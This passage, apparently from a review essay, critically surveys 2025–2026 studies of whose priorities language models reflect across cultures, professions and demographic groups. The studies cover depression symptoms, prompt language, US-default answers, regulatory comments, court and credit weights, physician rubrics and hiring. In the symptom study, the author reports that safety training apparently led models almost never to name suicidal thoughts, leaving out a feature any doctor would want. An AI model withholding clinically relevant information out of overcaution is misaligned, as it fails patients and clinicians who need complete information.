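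$$A = P(\text{bodily} \mid \text{Eastern persona}) - P(\text{bodily} \mid \text{Western persona})$$

A positive $A$ matches the clinical pattern. With English prompts, only 3 of the 30 combinations of model and prompt matched it, and most differences were tiny. When the prompts for the Eastern personas were in Japanese, Chinese or Hindi, $A$ rose in half of the combinations, but there was no significant improvement overall.

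The main reason is that the models chose much the same symptoms for everybody. In the table, a value of 1 would mean that the models chose a symptom at every opportunity.

| Symptom | Type | English prompts | Local-language prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Bodily | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Depressed mood | Psychological | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Loss of interest | Psychological | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Anger and irritability | Psychological | 0.22 | 0.41 |
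| Disturbed sleep | Bodily | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Suicidal thoughts | Psychological | 0.00 | 0.06 |

Sakai and colleagues suggest that safety training may explain why the models almost never picked suicidal thoughts. If so, a company's caution about the topic has led the models to leave out a feature that any doctor would want to know about.

They also ran the prompts without a nationality and concluded that the models' default is neither Western nor Eastern. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds because the models made almost the same choices for Western and Eastern personas, so the default could hardly have been closer to one than to the other. A better test would compare the default with the symptoms that real patients report in each country.

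This study is as direct as the Moral Machine work, because the models select features and don't just express opinions. It also has the same weakness, as the models could choose only from 14 symptoms based on DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, and physical pain isn't among them. Sakai and colleagues' own review of the clinical literature found that Indian psychiatrists prioritise pain as a symptom, but no model could choose it for an Indian patient. They acknowledge that the manual's Western origins may have limited their test. An open question about how depression shows itself would reveal whether models mention pain without being prompted.

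Four of the five models that gave usable answers were small, and the fifth was GPT-4o, so stronger models may well have learned the clinical pattern. But a screening tool that doesn't record where patients come from would still use the model's default list for everyone.

### Attention to context

Cultural psychologists report that, on average, people in East Asia pay more attention to context, while people in North America focus more on individual objects and their categories. Psychologists call the first style holistic and the second analytic. If language models showed the same difference, the language of a prompt could change which features they respond to.

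Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, found such a difference in OpenAI's GPT and in ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. They asked both models the same questions in Chinese and in English. According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*, some questions tested thinking style, such as whether someone's behaviour came from their personality or their situation, and others measured opinions, such as whether people should stick with their group through difficulties. The answers were more holistic and group-minded in Chinese, and more analytic and individualist in English.

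One of their examples resembles the patient letter. They asked GPT to help an insurance company choose between two slogans, one beginning "Your future, your peace of mind" and the other "Your family's future, your promise". GPT leaned towards the family slogan in Chinese and the individual one in English. A hospital that asked for a good letter in two languages might likewise get "involves the family" in only one of them. But this is only one pair of slogans, and they differ in more than the mention of family, since one offers peace of mind and the other a promise.

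Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, argue that the effect isn't robust. They object that Lu and colleagues tested only two models, used just 4 to 12 questions per task and didn't release the questions. In their four main experiments, they gave eight models 30 to 60 items in each language, and prompt language had no significant overall effect in any experiment. It did affect a few models on particular tasks, including GPT in two experiments and ERNIE in one.

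Sun and Wang's study has its own problems as a replication. They had to write new items, and they required the models to justify their answers, which Lu and colleagues had not done. In the experiment on personality and situation, they also told the models to respond as an average Chinese person, whichever language the prompt was in. Lu and colleagues had found that this kind of instruction moves a model's English answers towards its Chinese ones, so it may have removed the difference Sun and Wang were looking for.

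Sun and Wang also object to treating a model's answers as a sign of cultural thinking, since a model has no upbringing or sense of self. That is a fair criticism of the psychological language, but an audit doesn't need that language. If a company follows GPT's advice on slogans, the advice affects its customers regardless of how the model produced it.

*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of a prompt's language from that of a model's country of origin. The researchers gave ERNIE 4.5 and GPT-4o the same tasks in both languages, 100 times for each combination. In one task, the models described a picture, and the researchers counted the objects each description mentioned. In another, the models picked the two items that belong together from sets such as seagull, sky and dog. Pairing the seagull with the sky is relational, while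 pairing it with the dog is categorical, since both are animals. In a third, the models rated possible causes of an employee's repeated lateness.

| Measure | ERNIE, Chinese | ERNIE, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | GPT-4o, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects mentioned | 11.56 | 13.06 | 8.57 | 8.75 |
| Preference for relational pairs | 5.30 | 6.78 | 8.90 | 7.30 |
| Blame placed on the individual (1–7) | 4.66 | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.65 |

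If prompt language affected models as culture affects people, the Chinese columns would have more objects, more relational pairs and less individual blame. ERNIE followed the human pattern only for blame and reversed it on the other two measures. GPT-4o followed it only for relational pairs, and its other two differences weren't significant. Averaged over both models, the preference for relational pairs was almost the same in the two languages (7.10 and 7.04) because the models moved in opposite directions. An overall result of "no effect", like those Sun and Wang report, can hide opposite changes in individual models.

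Country of origin didn't predict the results either. The Chinese model mentioned more objects, but the American one made more relational pairs.

Of these tasks, picture description comes closest to proposal, because the model selects what to mention. But the researchers counted all objects, not just those in the background, so the result may only mean that ERNIE writes longer descriptions in English. The pairing task is a cleaner measure of whether a shared category or a relationship counts for more. Together, the three studies show that changing the language of a prompt can change what a model attends to, but they don't support the assumption that asking in Chinese gives an answer based on what Chinese people attend to.

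Hu and colleagues also asked the models how often they would ideally feel calm and other quiet, pleasant emotions. With English prompts, ERNIE gave the highest possible rating in all 100 runs. If a model rates everything this highly, its ratings can't show which things it would give up to get others, which is another reason to estimate weights from choices.

### When the prompt names no country

People often ask questions without saying where they are. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tests which country language models assume when this happens. The researchers wrote 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the legal drinking age and the emergency phone number, and put them to 32 models in 12 languages.

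In the 11 languages other than English, about 50% of responses included the US answer. Some countries share answers with the US (Indonesia has the same drinking age, for example), so 26% would have been expected from overlap alone. The difference ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 percentage points for Grok 4. On average across models, the responses included these kinds of US answer:

- In 17.5% of responses, the model gave a correct local answer and added the US one.
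- In 8.7%, several countries shared the language and the model chose an answer that was also the US one, such as 911 for a question in Spanish.
- In 6.5%, the US answer replaced the local one. Asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, one model gave the date of the US Constitution.

The 17.5% figure is less serious than it sounds. In the paper's example, a model asked in Korean for the user's international phone code listed the codes for Korea, the US and Canada, and Japan. That is a reasonable reply to someone who hasn't said where they are. The bias score also counts only US answers, so it doesn't measure whether models add Japanese or German ones as often. The 6.5% is more serious, because those users get a wrong answer with no sign that it's about another country.

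Models trained to follow instructions had a stronger US bias than their base models. Mor-Lan and colleagues connect this with a tendency to list several answers. The more answers instruction training led a model to list, the more its US bias grew.

The models also default to the more populous countries among those that share a language. In Spanish, they gave answers valid for Spain, Mexico and Argentina more often than they would have if they treated countries evenly, and answers valid for Honduras and Bolivia less often. A hospital in Honduras that asks its questions in Spanish may therefore get answers based on Mexican assumptions instead of US ones.

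Naming the country in the prompt helps, but it doesn't always work. Among models that were right more than 70% of the time, the more accurate ones gave the US answer in a larger share of their mistakes.

All of these questions have factual answers, so the study doesn't measure opinions or the importance of features. It is still relevant to features because many features make sense only in a particular place. A model that assumes a US hospital might list "explains what the insurance will cover" among the qualities of a good patient letter, which is of little use where treatment is free. Nobody has shown that models carry the US default over from facts to features, but similar questions that don't name a country could test this.

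### Advice on personal dilemmas

The evidence on opinions covers more recent models, including some from 2026. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten dilemmas. In one, a newly married woman's husband and both families want her to give up her career. In another, an eldest child has an opportunity abroad while ageing parents need support at home. The prompts indicated which of ten countries the user was from through the language, a sentence such as "I am from India", or both.

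Two other language models scored each of the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted from each rating a score for the user's country, based on one World Values Survey question for each dilemma. The average gap was +0.76, so the advice was more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was +1.85 for Nigeria and +0.82 for India. Japan was the only country with a negative gap, at −0.43. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models rely on an outdated stereotype of Japan as a group-minded society.

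These scores are indirect evidence about features because they show which side the advice took, not which considerations the models weighed. A model could discuss the parents' needs at length and still recommend the job abroad. The audit also provides more direct evidence. A judge scored how far each reply was oriented towards personal autonomy and towards the family, and the averages were about 4.6 for autonomy and 2.8 for family. Jeripity Venkata has released all the replies, so other researchers could record which considerations each one raises.

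The country results are weaker than they appear, even apart from the question of whether the survey creates part of the Western pattern. The next table separates the advice from the survey scores, using averages calculated from the audit's published figures.

| User's country | Advice | Survey | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.85 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |
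| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

Nigerian and Japanese users received advice with similar scores, so nearly all of the difference between their gaps comes from the survey scores. Japan's survey score is the maximum of 5.00 for four of the ten dilemmas, so the models' advice on those could not be more individualist than the survey. Nigeria's is at or just above the minimum of 1.00 for four, which leaves almost no room for the advice to be more collectivist.

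Jeripity Venkata says a score of 1 or 5 means a country's average lies at the end of a question's answer scale. That would require everyone surveyed there to give the same extreme answer. It seems more likely that the calculation stretched the scale until the most extreme countries reached its ends, which would make small differences between countries look large.

The survey questions don't fit the dilemmas well, either. For the two dilemmas about marriage, Jeripity Venkata uses item Q45 and labels it as attitudes to divorce. In that wave of the World Values Survey, Q45 asks whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. This undermines the explanation of the Japanese result, which relies partly on Japan's acceptance of divorce.

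The advice column is more informative. Replies to users in India were over a point less individualist than replies to users in the United States, so the models adapt somewhat. The models were also more individualist than the survey score for Americans, so the gap can't be explained simply by the models applying American values to everyone. But even this column relies on scores from two language models. Their prompt told them the user's country, so they may have scored the same advice differently for an Indian than for an American. Their scores were only moderately correlated, at 0.58.

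The audit supports a fairly modest conclusion, which is that current models tend to recommend the individual's own choice in family matters.

### Criteria written by Arabic-speaking experts

In the studies so far, researchers chose the features and used them to compare models with people. For *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026) had members of two cultures write the criteria. Egyptian and Iraqi experts wrote 103 questions in their own dialects, about half on culture and half on language, and a rubric for each question. They wrote the positive criteria from their own ideal answer before seeing any of the responses they would grade, then added penalties for the errors they found in each response.

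One question is what Iraqis call the 25,000 and 10,000 dinar banknotes. The everyday names come from the notes' colours, red and green. The rubric gives 10 points for each name, 8 for explaining where the names come from, 5 for discussing only those two notes and 4 for natural Iraqi phrasing. A response from Meta's Muse Spark earned none of these points and lost 26 in penalties, most of them for invented or misused names. It also lost 2 points for ending with a request for more information. Someone else might have considered that request polite, so even a rubric about facts includes its author's views on good manners.

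Five language models then graded the responses with the experts' rubrics. The judges received the criteria and weights but not the experts' verdicts, and no judge graded a model from its own company. GPT-5.4's scores were closest to the experts', differing by an average of 10.2 percentage points. Grok 4.3's were furthest, at 13.0 points. On average, four of the five judges scored the responses higher than the experts did.

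All five models' scores differed more from the experts' scores on the cultural questions than on the linguistic ones. For GPT-5.4, the average difference was 12.2 points on culture and 8.2 on language. Since the experts had already named and weighted the criteria, this is direct evidence about scoring.

Abdoli and colleagues think the cause is implicit criteria, which a judge can apply only by knowing what a native speaker would notice. "Uses authentic Iraqi dialect and natural phrasing" is implicit, while "Names the red note" is explicit because the judge can look for the word. The explanation is plausible, and the experts labeled each criterion as explicit or implicit. But the researchers compare cultural questions with linguistic ones, and leave comparing explicit and implicit criteria to future work.

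Another possible explanation is that experts themselves disagree more about culture than about grammar, as Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists did about boundaries. In that case, the judges would look worse on culture even if they were as good as a second expert. A single expert graded each response, so the study can't show how much two Iraqi experts would have disagreed. All three graded models scored higher on the Egyptian questions, but the researchers decline to conclude that models know more about Egypt, because the Egyptian experts graded more leniently than the Iraqi ones.

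They advise experts to write the necessary cultural knowledge into each criterion, so that a judge doesn't have to supply it. This works well for banknotes but is harder for the patient letter. Suppose a reader in Baghdad wants the letter to address the family respectfully. A judge may not know what counts as respectful there. If the reader rewrites the criterion as "greets the eldest relative by title", any judge can check it, but a letter that shows respect in some other way loses the points.

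## Evidence on professions and institutions

People in different lines of work look for different things in the same document. US federal agencies have to invite public comments on the regulations they propose and answer the significant ones. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million of these comments and used a language model to label each claim's main topic. Industry wrote mostly about costs (63% of claims) and law firms about legal authority (67%), while labour unions wrote most often about safety (39%). Commenters choose their own points instead of picking from a list, so the comments can reveal considerations that a model leaves out.

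### What models say about proposed regulations

The researchers turned 558 of the proposals into a test called DOCKETBench. A model reads a proposal's provisions and lists points about how the regulation should change, each attached to a provision. GPT-4o-mini then compares each point with the three most similar points from real comments and labels each pair as the same, opposing, related or different. The appendix describes the task as anticipating what commenters will claim, so a model's list may reflect what it predicts others will raise as well as what it treats as important.

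Across five models, only 18% to 30% of the models' points matched one that a person had made. The models made 27% to 40% of the points that people made. More than half of the models' points were about a topic that somebody had commented on, but nobody had made the same point.

A model's point that matches no human point may still be good, since commenters overlook things too. The test also limits how many human points a model can match. GPT-5-mini wrote about 47 points per proposal, so with three comparisons per point it could match at most about 141 human points, while one proposal had 12,857.

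The kinds of argument differed more clearly. A procedural argument might be that a provision is vague or lacks detail about how it will work, while a normative argument appeals to values such as fairness.

| Type of argument | GPT-5-mini | People |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| Technical | 16.9% | 22.1% |
| Legal | 12.4% | 16.2% |
| Economic | 5.1% | 13.6% |
| Normative | 4.5% | 26.6% |
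| From experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5-mini recommended modifying a provision in 85.9% of its points, compared with 43.8% for people. It opposed a provision outright in 5.1% of its points, compared with 30.4% for people. Asking how a regulation should change invites modifications, which may explain part of the difference. But it doesn't explain why the models commented on nearly every provision while people commented on fewer than half.

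This is direct evidence about which features models propose. If the same habits carried over to the patient letter, a model might ask for clearer wording in every paragraph and never mention the family.

### Raising a point and taking a side

A model's answer can address a group's concern and still oppose the group's position. If a union asks for shorter shifts for pilots and a model recommends longer ones, both treat shift length as relevant but differ on what the limit should be.

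To find out whose side the models took, Spangher and colleagues used only the pairs in which the model and the commenter addressed the same point. For each group of commenters, they calculated

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{same}}{\text{same} + \text{opposing}}$$

| | Government | Industry | Individuals | Labour unions | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68% | 59% | 57% | 38% | 57% |
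| GPT-5-mini | 65% | 60% | 59% | 48% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 66% | 68% | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47% | 44% | 41% | 26% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 55% | 49% | 46% | 53% |

Four of the five models agreed most with government commenters. Four agreed least with labour unions, while the fifth, Llama-3.1-8B, agreed least with expert organisations, at 40%. The gap was small for GPT-5, the strongest model in the test, though GPT-5 is well behind the best models of late 2026.

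These percentages cover only the 21% to 30% of the models' points that clearly agreed or disagreed with a real one, and they don't show that the models overlooked unions. To test that, the researchers calculated how many matches each group would get if the matches on each proposal were distributed at random among its commenters. Averaged over ten runs, every group's count was within 4% of that number. An earlier version of the calculation had made unions look heavily over-represented, but only because unions often comment on proposals that attract few comments, where any claim is more likely to be matched. The paper's figures suggest that the models miss claims from every group at about the same rate, although it concludes that models rarely say what unions, advocates or individuals said.

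The low agreement with unions might reflect an unusual bias against them in the models, or it might be that few commenters share the unions' views. To test this, Spangher and colleagues compared randomly chosen real comments with others on the same proposal. People agreed with each other 75% of the time overall and with unions 67%, but the union figure comes from only six pairs. A larger test, with 112 union pairs, used comments on other proposals from the same agency. Those commenters agreed with unions 14% of the time and with other groups 23% to 36%.

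The levels in the larger test can't be compared with those in the table, because the comments concerned different regulations and a different model judged them. But the gap between unions and everyone else was proportionally wider in that test than for any of the five models. The main text says that models side with unions even less than people do, while the appendix says they are no more opposed to unions than other commenters are. The appendix has the better evidence, although only a large comparison within the same proposals would settle the question.

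Part of the gap arises because three quarters of the union claims in the benchmark concern safety, compared with 14% of other groups' claims, and the models tended to side against safety arguments whoever made them. Adjusting for the type of argument removed about half the gap. The models were also inconsistent when they took a position on a union claim, arguing both sides in the same run 33% of the time, about twice the rate for other claims.

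GPT-4o-mini's "opposing" label is unreliable. When four other models checked a sample, they confirmed the label only 18% to 33% of the time and usually called the pair related instead. Two other judges that relabelled all the pairs still found the lowest agreement with unions, so the ranking of the groups is more reliable than the percentages. Telling a model to write as a union changed which side it took more than which points it raised, so it seems unable to predict what unions would raise.

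### A court's priorities and a bank's

DOCKETBench shows which considerations models raise but not how they weigh them against each other. Weller and Barkett studied those trade-offs by comparing models' weights with those of two institutions, using the cosine measure described earlier.

The first institution was the European Court of Human Rights. The sample was 1,000 of its decisions on Article 6, the right to a fair trial, half of which found a violation. GPT-5.4-mini coded the cases for 45 yes-or-no features, covering matters such as delay, access to a lawyer and the integrity of the tribunal. Ten models then decided the cases from structured profiles.

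The cosine between a model's weights and the court's ranged from −0.211 to 0.844. Six models were above 0.59, and the other four were near zero or below. A model's price and its performance on general benchmarks didn't predict its cosine.

Weller and Barkett then added the court's priorities to the prompt, describing the features with the largest weights as strong indicators and the others as moderate or weak. The table shows five models for which they report the change.

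| Model | Cosine without the court's weights | Cosine with them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.844 | 0.889 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.824 | 0.869 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.592 | 0.768 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.057 | 0.625 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.211 | 0.695 |

When the models were given the court's priorities, the weights of eight of the ten moved closer to the court's, and the change was statistically significant for Minimax, Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4-nano. Those models could apply the court's priorities when given them, but didn't apply them by default. Showing a model how its weights differed from the court's and asking it to correct itself was less reliable. Claude Haiku's cosine similarity rose by 0.755, but Grok 4.1 Fast's fell by 0.346 from a starting value of 0.842.

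The court's weights are a rough summary and leave out much of the judges' reasoning. The regression predicted the court's decisions with a score of only 0.714, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4-mini may also have been helped by having coded the features, though Grok came just as close to the court without that advantage.

The second comparison used a German dataset that rates 1,000 people as good or bad credit risks and describes each by 20 features, such as loan length and employment. The cosines for five models ranged from −0.246 to 0.057. When the prompt included the bank's weights, every model moved closer to them, but the highest cosine was only 0.207.

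A regression on the same features predicted the models' decisions well, so they weren't answering at random. But they agreed with the bank's ratings only 44% to 54% of the time, on a sample where guessing would give 50%. A regression fitted to the bank's own ratings reached 71.5%. The cosines may therefore be low because the models are bad at this task, not because they disagree with the bank about what matters.

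Matching the bank's weights more closely could also mean copying discrimination, because the bank gave weight to whether someone is a foreign worker and to personal status and sex, which the dataset records as one feature. Each of these two features counted for about as much as legitimate ones such as housing.

The models relied on foreign-worker status and on personal status and sex less than the bank did, and including the bank's weights in the prompt didn't close the gap. With those weights in the prompt, the models' average weight on the applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35, and on the length of the loan from 0.06 to 0.18. But the weight on foreign-worker status fell for four models and stayed the same for the fifth, and the average weight on personal status and sex hardly changed. The models may have learned in training not to use such features. Weller and Barkett say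 they can't yet distinguish this from a general inability to adopt an arbitrary policy.

But avoiding discrimination can't explain the low cosines. The two features make up a small enough part of the bank's weights that a model could ignore both, copy everything else and still have a cosine above 0.8. A bank might want a model to match its judgment on loan length but differ from it on sex, which is another reason to publish the weights along with the cosine.

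The ratings also may not be the bank's judgments. Weller and Barkett treat them as decisions by credit officers, but according to other descriptions of the dataset, they record whether borrowers repaid loans they had already received. If so, the weights would show what predicted repayment rather than what the officers thought was important.

### Criteria written by models and by physicians

Physicians have written down their priorities, whereas a bank's past ratings show its priorities only indirectly. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, so researchers can check which of those criteria a model would have proposed.

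In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) had Qwen3-14B, a small open model, write criteria for HealthBench conversations. In one, a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgical unit asks what to do if there are complications. The model's criteria concentrate on warning signs and getting her to a hospital quickly. The physicians' criteria also covered these, but gave points for advice on what to do in the meantime, such as raising the hips if the umbilical cord comes out first, or massaging the uterus if there is heavy bleeding after the birth. They deducted points for manoeuvres that a woman in labour could never perform on herself. The model's list has no such practical detail, and one of its criteria discourages managing any complications at home without professional care.

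The physicians' list isn't entirely consistent either. One criterion rewards telling her that light pressure may help a prolonged labour, while another penalises advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions.

Overall, 56.4% of the physicians' criteria had no counterpart on the model's list, and 55.7% of the model's criteria had none on the physicians' list. These figures depend heavily on how similar two criteria must be to count as a match. Lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 cut the share of unmatched model criteria to 8.7%. Dhole and Agichtein call these unmatched model criteria hallucinations, as RubricBench does.

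*RubricRAG* also scored the same responses with the physicians' criteria and with the model's. The correlation between the scores was 0.426, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It rose to 0.545 when the model first saw physicians' criteria for similar questions, the method the paper is named after. Some of the disagreement may come from mistakes in assigning points rather than from different priorities. In the childbirth example, the model deducts points for things it presumably meant to reward, such as not playing down the urgency. A judge that applied these criteria literally would mark good answers down, which may be why the model's criteria gave an average score of −0.035, compared with 0.366 for the physicians'.

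*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on 105 HealthBench conversations. GPT-5.6-Terra answered each question, then edited its answer to meet every criterion in a model-written rubric, changing as little else as possible. If the rubric captured what the physicians wanted, the edited answer should also have met more of the physicians' criteria.

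Editing answers to meet model-written criteria mostly didn't help them meet physicians' criteria. With criteria from Claude Opus 5, the edited answers met a net 11% of the physicians' criteria that the originals had failed. With criteria from Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the gain wasn't significantly above zero. But when GPT-5.6-Terra edited its answers to fail the model-written criteria, they failed 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria they had met before. The researchers found the same pattern when they changed one criterion at a time. Editing an answer to meet a model-written criterion it had failed had no effect on the physicians' scores for 82% to 87% of those criteria.

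The models therefore seem to identify many of the basics that a good answer already covers, but few of the further things physicians would add. This is a problem for training, because a rubric is supposed to make good answers better. But some of these additions may be one physician's personal requirements, and Skalnes and colleagues didn't test whether a second physician's criteria would have done any better.

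In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) compared clinicians with each other and with a language model. For each of 823 cases, two clinicians and OpenAI's o3 wrote separate rubrics for notes that an AI system had made from recordings of medical visits. The researchers measured the correlation between the rubrics' rankings of the notes. For the first four versions of the system, the two clinicians agreed with each other more (0.47 to 0.57) than with o3 (0.34 to 0.44). For the last three, they agreed with o3 (0.42 to 0.46) at least as much as with each other (0.38 to 0.43).

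This is the best evidence that a model's criteria can stand in for a clinician's, but it is weaker than it looks. Half of the later notes scored about 95% or more, which left little to rank. Every rubric also had to include criteria on completeness and on not repeating the patient's chart. These made up two of the roughly five criteria in a typical rubric, so some agreement was built in. The company that makes the system funded the rubrics and employs several of the researchers. Shah and colleagues point out that two rubrics can rank notes identically while emphasising different things. The task was to record a visit accurately, which leaves less room for disagreement than advising a patient.

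Future comparisons between models' criteria and experts' criteria may be harder to interpret, because experts increasingly start from a model's draft. For *Xpertbench* (2026), which covers finance, law, medicine and other fields, Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted each rubric and experts then revised it. A close match between a model's criteria and rubrics written this way could partly reflect the draft.

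### What physicians' criteria may leave out

Even a model that reproduced the physicians' criteria exactly might miss things patients care about. The clinicians Shah and colleagues surveyed said patients' emotions were among the hardest things to turn into criteria. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, traced 881 of the 1,135 criteria in a related benchmark, HealthBench Professional, to passages in clinical guidelines. Another 150 concerned non-medical matters such as formatting or asking for more context. Guidelines are a good source for judging whether advice is safe, but they may not cover whether a letter is reassuring or whom it should address.

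*Beyond the Rubric* (2025) used HealthBench to test an Indian chatbot for sexual and reproductive health. It reports that many of the benchmark's questions and criteria seemed to be in the voice of health professionals rather than ordinary users. The criteria also penalised some answers for citing Indian laws or prices, because they assumed US legal protections or costs in dollars. These are the researchers' observations, not patients' ratings.

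*Between Knowledge and Care* (2026) asked patients and physicians about AI advice on type 2 diabetes. Patients rated convenience and accessibility highest, while physicians worried about missing warnings and misleading framing. The researchers suggest that patients compare the AI with having no information, whereas physicians compare it with adequate care.

An earlier paper with the same title (2025) reports that several physicians objected when an AI set out the advantages and disadvantages of each option evenly, without saying which to avoid. One called this neutrality "dangerous" for high-risk patients. A reader from group 1 might see the same neutrality as the main virtue of a good patient letter. Physicians' criteria could therefore differ from group 1's on f1 as well as from group 2's on f2.

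The diabetes study can't show how large such differences are, because the patients and physicians didn't rate the same answers. An audit like the one described earlier, with patients and physicians as the reference groups, would measure the differences directly. None of these studies ran such an audit, so they give good reason to suspect that patients' priorities are missing from physicians' criteria but don't show which ones or how often.

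### Do models reason like one profession?

Spangher and colleagues suggest that a model which summarises public comments in procedural terms gives an agency "what the median lawyer would have said". Proposed regulations are written in the language of lawyers and agency staff, which the researchers think draws a model towards the kinds of argument those people make. They didn't test this explanation.

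Their figures don't fit the comparison with lawyers very well. Law firms commented mainly on legal and constitutional questions, and only 3.7% of their claims were procedural objections. GPT-5-mini produced legal arguments less often than commenters in general did. Its usual criticism was that a provision was unclear or lacked detail, which an editor could point out without knowing any law.

The court and bank studies are even harder to reconcile with a single professional outlook. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano come from the same company, yet their weights were the closest to the court's and the furthest from it. When five models judged the same loan applicants, DeepSeek-v3.2 rated 5.5% of them good risks, while GPT-5.4-mini rated 68% good risks. If all the models reasoned like bankers, or like lawyers, their judgments should have been much closer together.

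Models may still tend to propose similar features while weighting them differently. The models in DOCKETBench all covered most of each proposal, whereas the models in the court study received the same features and used them very differently. The two studies used different models and tasks, so this is only a possible explanation. But a hospital that has checked one model's priorities against its doctors' would need to check again before switching to another model, even one from the same company.

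## Evidence on demographic groups

Suppose older patients care more than younger ones about whether a hospital letter involves the family. A language model that leaves the family out of every letter treats all patients alike, but its choice matches the younger patients' priorities. Another model might involve the family in every letter but explain fewer options when the patient is over 70. That model treats older patients differently, regardless of which group's priorities its judgments match. A researcher can detect the first problem by comparing the model's judgments with those of each group, and the second by changing only the patient's group and checking whether the output changes.

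### How a model weighs job candidates

*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) studied how Gemini 2.0 Flash matches freelance software developers in France with projects. The researchers work for Malt, a freelance marketplace that uses this model. They built 10,800 profiles from every combination of attributes such as experience, skills, daily rate and reputation on the site. First names suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arab man. Gemini scored each profile against 16 project descriptions on a scale from 0 to 10, where 2.5 means a 25% chance of being hired.

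Because the attributes varied independently, a regression could estimate each one's effect. A weighted sum of the attributes fitted the scores closely (R² = 0.90), so Gemini behaved much like the linear rewards described earlier. The table shows how the score changed when a candidate differed in one respect from a well-matched European man with a master's degree.

| Difference | Effect on score |
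|---|---|
| Too little experience | −2.25 |
| No reputation on the site | −1.2 |
| Skills far from those required | −0.7 |
| Daily rate above or below the client's | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Prefers remote work, but the client requires on-site | −0.5 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of master's | −0.06 |
| Female name | +0.002 (not significant) |
| Arabic name | +0.001 (not significant) |

The order depends partly on how far the researchers varied each attribute. For example, the least experienced candidates had only one year of experience when clients wanted five. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the test with writers of search-engine content and found that skills counted for much more, which they suspect was partly because of the alternative skills they chose.

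Gemini's penalty for a low daily rate contains an assumption about why freelancers charge less. In one explanation, Gemini wrote that a rate below the client's offer "may indicate limited experience", but a freelancer may also charge less to win a first client or because they urgently need money. Since the prompt asked for the probability of being hired, the penalty could be Gemini's prediction of how recruiters behave and not a view of how they should behave.

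The names had almost no effect on average, but Gemini weighed the other attributes slightly differently depending on the name. A perfectly matched candidate with an Arabic name scored 0.026 lower than a European man. Gemini penalised Arabic-named candidates 0.071 less than European men for too little experience, but 0.068 more for having no reputation. Together, these differences put an Arabic-named candidate about 0.05 ahead if his only weakness was experience and about 0.09 behind if it was reputation. Gemini penalised women more for charging too little and for coming from a different industry, but less for charging too much or lacking experience. Candidates with a bachelor's degree started almost 0.10 lower, but Gemini then penalised them 0.066 less for lacking experience.

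The effects Hoffmann and colleagues report are too small to support their conclusion that Gemini applies "fundamentally different evaluation criteria" to different groups. A difference of 0.09 is less than one percentage point in the chance of being hired, and with 172,800 scored pairs even tiny differences can be statistically significant. Their claim that penalties are more severe for minority candidates with weaker signals is true of reputation, but too little experience, the weakness with the largest penalty, was penalized less in Arabic-named candidates.

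Two further tests were more concerning. When Gemini ranked three candidates against each other instead of scoring them one at a time, names and education mattered more, perhaps because they helped separate otherwise similar candidates. In content writing, where most freelancers on the site are women, candidates with female names scored significantly lower on average. An audit of one occupation with one kind of prompt can therefore miss differences in treatment that appear elsewhere.

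The study doesn't show whose judgments of candidates Gemini's ratings match, because no human recruiters took part. Hoffmann and colleagues describe a possible comparison in which recruiters would rate the same invented profiles. The recruiters would know that the site would use their ratings to recommend real freelancers to them, which would give them a reason to answer honestly. The same regression could then estimate the recruiters' weights for comparison with Gemini's. A close match might still be undesirable, as with the protected attributes in the bank's credit ratings.

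*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) describes a simpler design in which pairs of invented candidates apply for real job postings. The candidates in each pair have the same education and work history and differ only in their names, which suggest different races or genders. This directly tests whether candidates are treated differently by race or gender, but without varying the qualifications it can't show how much each one counts or whether it counts equally for everyone.

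### Whose opinions reward models match

Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested whether reward models share the opinions of particular groups. The questions came from OpinionQA, a set of US opinion surveys that records each respondent's age, income, religion and other traits. A reward model doesn't answer questions, so Yang gave each of seven open reward models a question $q$ together with one possible answer at a time. The rewards $r$ then become a distribution over the answers:

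$$P(\omega \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,\omega)}}{\sum_c e^{r(q,c)}}$$

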